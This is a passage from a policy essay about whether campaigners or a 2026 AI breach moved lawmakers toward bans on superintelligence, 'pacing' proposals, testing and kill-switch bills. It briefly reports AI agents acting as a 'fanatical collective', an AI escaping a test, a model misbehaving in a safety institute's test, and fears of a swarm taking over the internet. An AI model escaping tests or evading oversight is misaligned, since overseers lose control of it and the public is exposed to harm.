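The breach did move the most influential of those insiders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He did not credit campaigners, but this is weak evidence that they had no influence, since he has no reason to thank people who want to end his company's main line of work.

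The timing also fits the theory that Amodei was trying to head off a ban. Sanders, Sobel and the 70 lawmakers all acted in the nine days before his essay, and a chief executive facing bills with long prison sentences has a motive to propose something milder. But neither bill was close to passing, and his language came from his own industry, whose employees had already called for "pacing the frontier".

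Sobel's bill cannot have been a response to the breach, because ControlAI published its draft two months before the breach. The incidents probably helped the bill find supporters. The lawmakers' letter appeared in the same week as Hubinger's estimate, and BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of a Guardian report, links the two.

Lieu and Moran also seem to have drafted their bill earlier and waited for a good time to announce it. They announced it two days after OpenAI's admission, and they are unlikely to have written its detailed thresholds in that time. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and the events that could trigger a shutdown include conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage.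 Lieu cited the breach and the White House's own restrictions on new models as reasons for urgency.

The campaigns for a ban deserve little credit for that bill. Its named backers were the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, and Lieu had signed a warning about extinction in 2023, before ControlAI briefed anyone. ControlAI might have helped indirectly, since by spring 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices.

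In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon described a pattern in which advocates keep a finished proposal ready until a crisis makes politicians want one. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the American drug industry in 1959, mainly over its prices. His bill was stuck until the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress passed it that October, keeping its rules on testing drugs but dropping his main plans to lower prices.

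A crisis can therefore get a bill passed and still change what is in it. In the Hugging Face breach, an AI escaped a test, which is a better argument for shutdown powers and mandatory testing than for a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built. Most of the proposals that followed stopped short of a ban. In her letter to the AI minister on 4 September, Chi Onwurah asked about incident reporting and containment and did not mention superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act the same month, which would produce voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Ro Khanna went much further. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes his plan to outlaw self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist.

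Norway and Finland, where ControlAI lists no work, organised the September call for testing. Both national bills to ban superintelligence appeared in countries where ControlAI has staff. This suggests that the incidents spread the alarm widely, while the campaigns influenced what a minority of lawmakers asked for. But two bills are a small sample, and ControlAI picked countries that matter to AI and where English-speaking campaigners could get a hearing.

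Britain also changed its prime minister in the month of the breach. By 30 July, Berger was praising the new prime minister, Burnham, for appointing an AI minister who would attend Cabinet. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but that was before May, under Burnham's predecessor. Burnham attributed his November statement to the AI Security Institute, people in the AI companies and other leaders. The institute had watched a model misbehave in its own test, which probably affected its advice more than any campaigner could.

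ControlAI can fairly claim credit for the British bill and much of its support. Its claim to the American ban is weaker, because the ban's sponsor had already been calling for a pause on advanced AI. The autumn's turn towards testing, incident reports and a G20 compact would probably have happened without any of the three groups, though perhaps fewer lawmakers would have called it inadequate.

### Industry access and election money

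The campaigners also faced opponents with far better access. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings between the British government and the AI industry or its allies from October 2024 to December 2025. The science and technology department alone held 314 of them, about five a week. Google and its DeepMind subsidiary had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry organisations combined. Twelve AI organisations also employed outside lobbying firms.

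Comparing these figures with ControlAI's total of about one ministerial meeting exaggerates the imbalance, because the campaign mainly seeks out backbenchers. The paper acknowledges this, and notes that nobody publishes records of MPs' meetings, conversations with ministers' political advisers or informal contacts. Ministers meet companies as part of their job, and a meeting about AI may concern a new data centre or training for workers. None of the published records shows a company arguing against a ban.

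The count also ends seven months before the breach, so it describes the conditions the campaign worked in but cannot explain what changed in 2026. By autumn some people in the industry were asking for intervention, and Burnham said they had influenced him. Their access to ministers may well have done more to advance regulation that month than the campaigners' briefings did.

In the United States, the industry also spends on elections. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed for the 2026 midterms. That is about 14 times what MIRI spent in 2025. The committee wants a single light national standard for AI in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored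 his state's AI safety law. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has written that slowing AI down "will cost lives", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

Anthropic funded the opposing side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. The large sums therefore backed either light or moderate rules, and no comparable committee supported candidates who wanted a ban. The threat of a well-funded opponent might also have kept some legislators quiet, which voting records would not show.

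The industry's spending had not achieved its main goal by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress, one each from Don Beyer and colleagues, Adam Schiff, and Lori Trahan. Each would set up a regulator that tests advanced models and can block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which the article calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. None would prohibit superintelligence.

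### Do the companies' proposals help a ban or replace it?

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which he said would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting".

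The second essay, on 30 November, turned this into principles for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, testing by government or licensed auditors, evaluators inside every frontier company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and further measures to control the pace of frontier development. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

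Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project put these delays into their model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the group thinks its figure for the training delay is slightly too low. Even so, Amodei's strictest measure would gain a few months, while ControlAI wants 20 years without superintelligence.

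OpenAI's proposal sounds closer to a prohibition. Sam Altman and Brockman, who had helped to fund Leading the Future, wrote on 30 November that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. This resembles the Statement on Superintelligence, which would also lift its ban once developers could build the technology safely. But the proposal has large gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that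 broke the rules.

One suggestion is to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Drafters of a ban could use this score, since a court can't easily decide whether a system is smarter than people. But perplexity is an imperfect guide to danger, because further training can turn a good predictor of text into a good hacker without changing the score much. Lifland and his colleagues object more broadly to rules that tie each new level of capability to proof of safety. Given the current state of risk assessment, they expect every decision under such rules to be a contested judgement.

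Campaigners had rejected this kind of offer even before the breach. In June 2026 ControlAI staff argued in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that companies would use their statements to placate all sides while pursuing superintelligence at full speed. A commenter saw a contradiction, because a company already doing everything the accelerationists want would not need to placate them. Amadori criticised an earlier Amodei essay in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment. Amodei has since moved towards part of that demand. He now wants governments to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, but he still relies mainly on American law.

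Other critics care more about who would control the pace of development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse but asked why the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Trent calls pacing a moat that protects the companies already in front. That is only partly fair, because rules that slowed everyone equally would preserve Anthropic's lead, but an agreement to share evaluators and blocking powers would subject its own models to them too. OpenAI says its pause in training in September came "at a real competitive cost".

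CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then go on to build superintelligence. If so, pacing is a step toward the superintelligence that campaigners want to prevent, and CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that by competing to build superintelligence responsibly, Anthropic encourages others to compete to build it. He nonetheless supports Amodei's positions on state laws and on keeping companies liable for harm.

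The proposals make it much easier to open with the extinction argument, since a campaigner can now hand a lawmaker an essay by the head of a leading AI company saying that the industry must slow down. Evaluators with inside access would also give governments practice in the inspections a treaty would require.

But lawmakers can adopt the companies' remedy instead of the campaigners'. Many of the people who signed the July letter do not want a pause. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks most of them want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and want only to avoid something enormously faster. The word "pacing" has already spread further than "pause". The UN secretary-general called for "responsible pacing" in September. The three bills in Congress also look more like Amodei's principles than like the ban. However, Schiff's would require a company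 to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and ControlAI has asked for licensing since before the breach.

Nobody can yet tell whether any legislator who would have supported a ban has settled for pacing. The clearest test will come when the new Congress takes up AI that improves AI. Casar wants to prohibit it, Khanna would prohibit it until safeguards exist, and Amodei would allow it after a wait of two or three months. If members who spoke of extinction in September vote for the wait and then lose interest, the companies' proposal will have displaced the ban. Miotti responded to that risk in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) by arguing that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

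### What evidence would settle it

A few lawmakers have said what moved them. Lord Hunt, for example, thanked ControlAI when he opened his debate in January. Researchers could ask every signatory of the September letter when they first heard the argument, from whom, and why they signed that week. The answers would help, though politicians tend to credit their own judgement and may misremember. Researchers could also easily compare the letter's signatories with ControlAI's published list of supporters. Many names missing from that list would suggest that the news had reached people the briefings had not.

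ControlAI's meeting diary would be better evidence. A researcher could compare the lawmakers it had briefed before 21 July with those who had agreed to a meeting but were still waiting for it. Both groups were willing to listen, so if the briefed lawmakers asked more questions and gave more speeches about superintelligence that autumn, the briefing was probably the reason. If both groups spoke up equally, the news was enough to prompt them.

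Comparing Canada and Australia would partly separate the campaign's effect from that of events. The two countries have similar parliaments and the same main ally, but ControlAI has worked intensively in Canada and lists no staff in Australia. The measure would be how often members of each parliament raised superintelligence before and after July. Australia would not be entirely free of campaigning, because PauseAI has volunteers in many countries.

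ControlAI could also run an experiment. It cannot write to all 630 members of the German Bundestag at once, so it could choose at random whom to approach first. Comparing the members it had contacted with those still waiting a few months later would show how much its work adds, since both groups would have been exposed to the same news.
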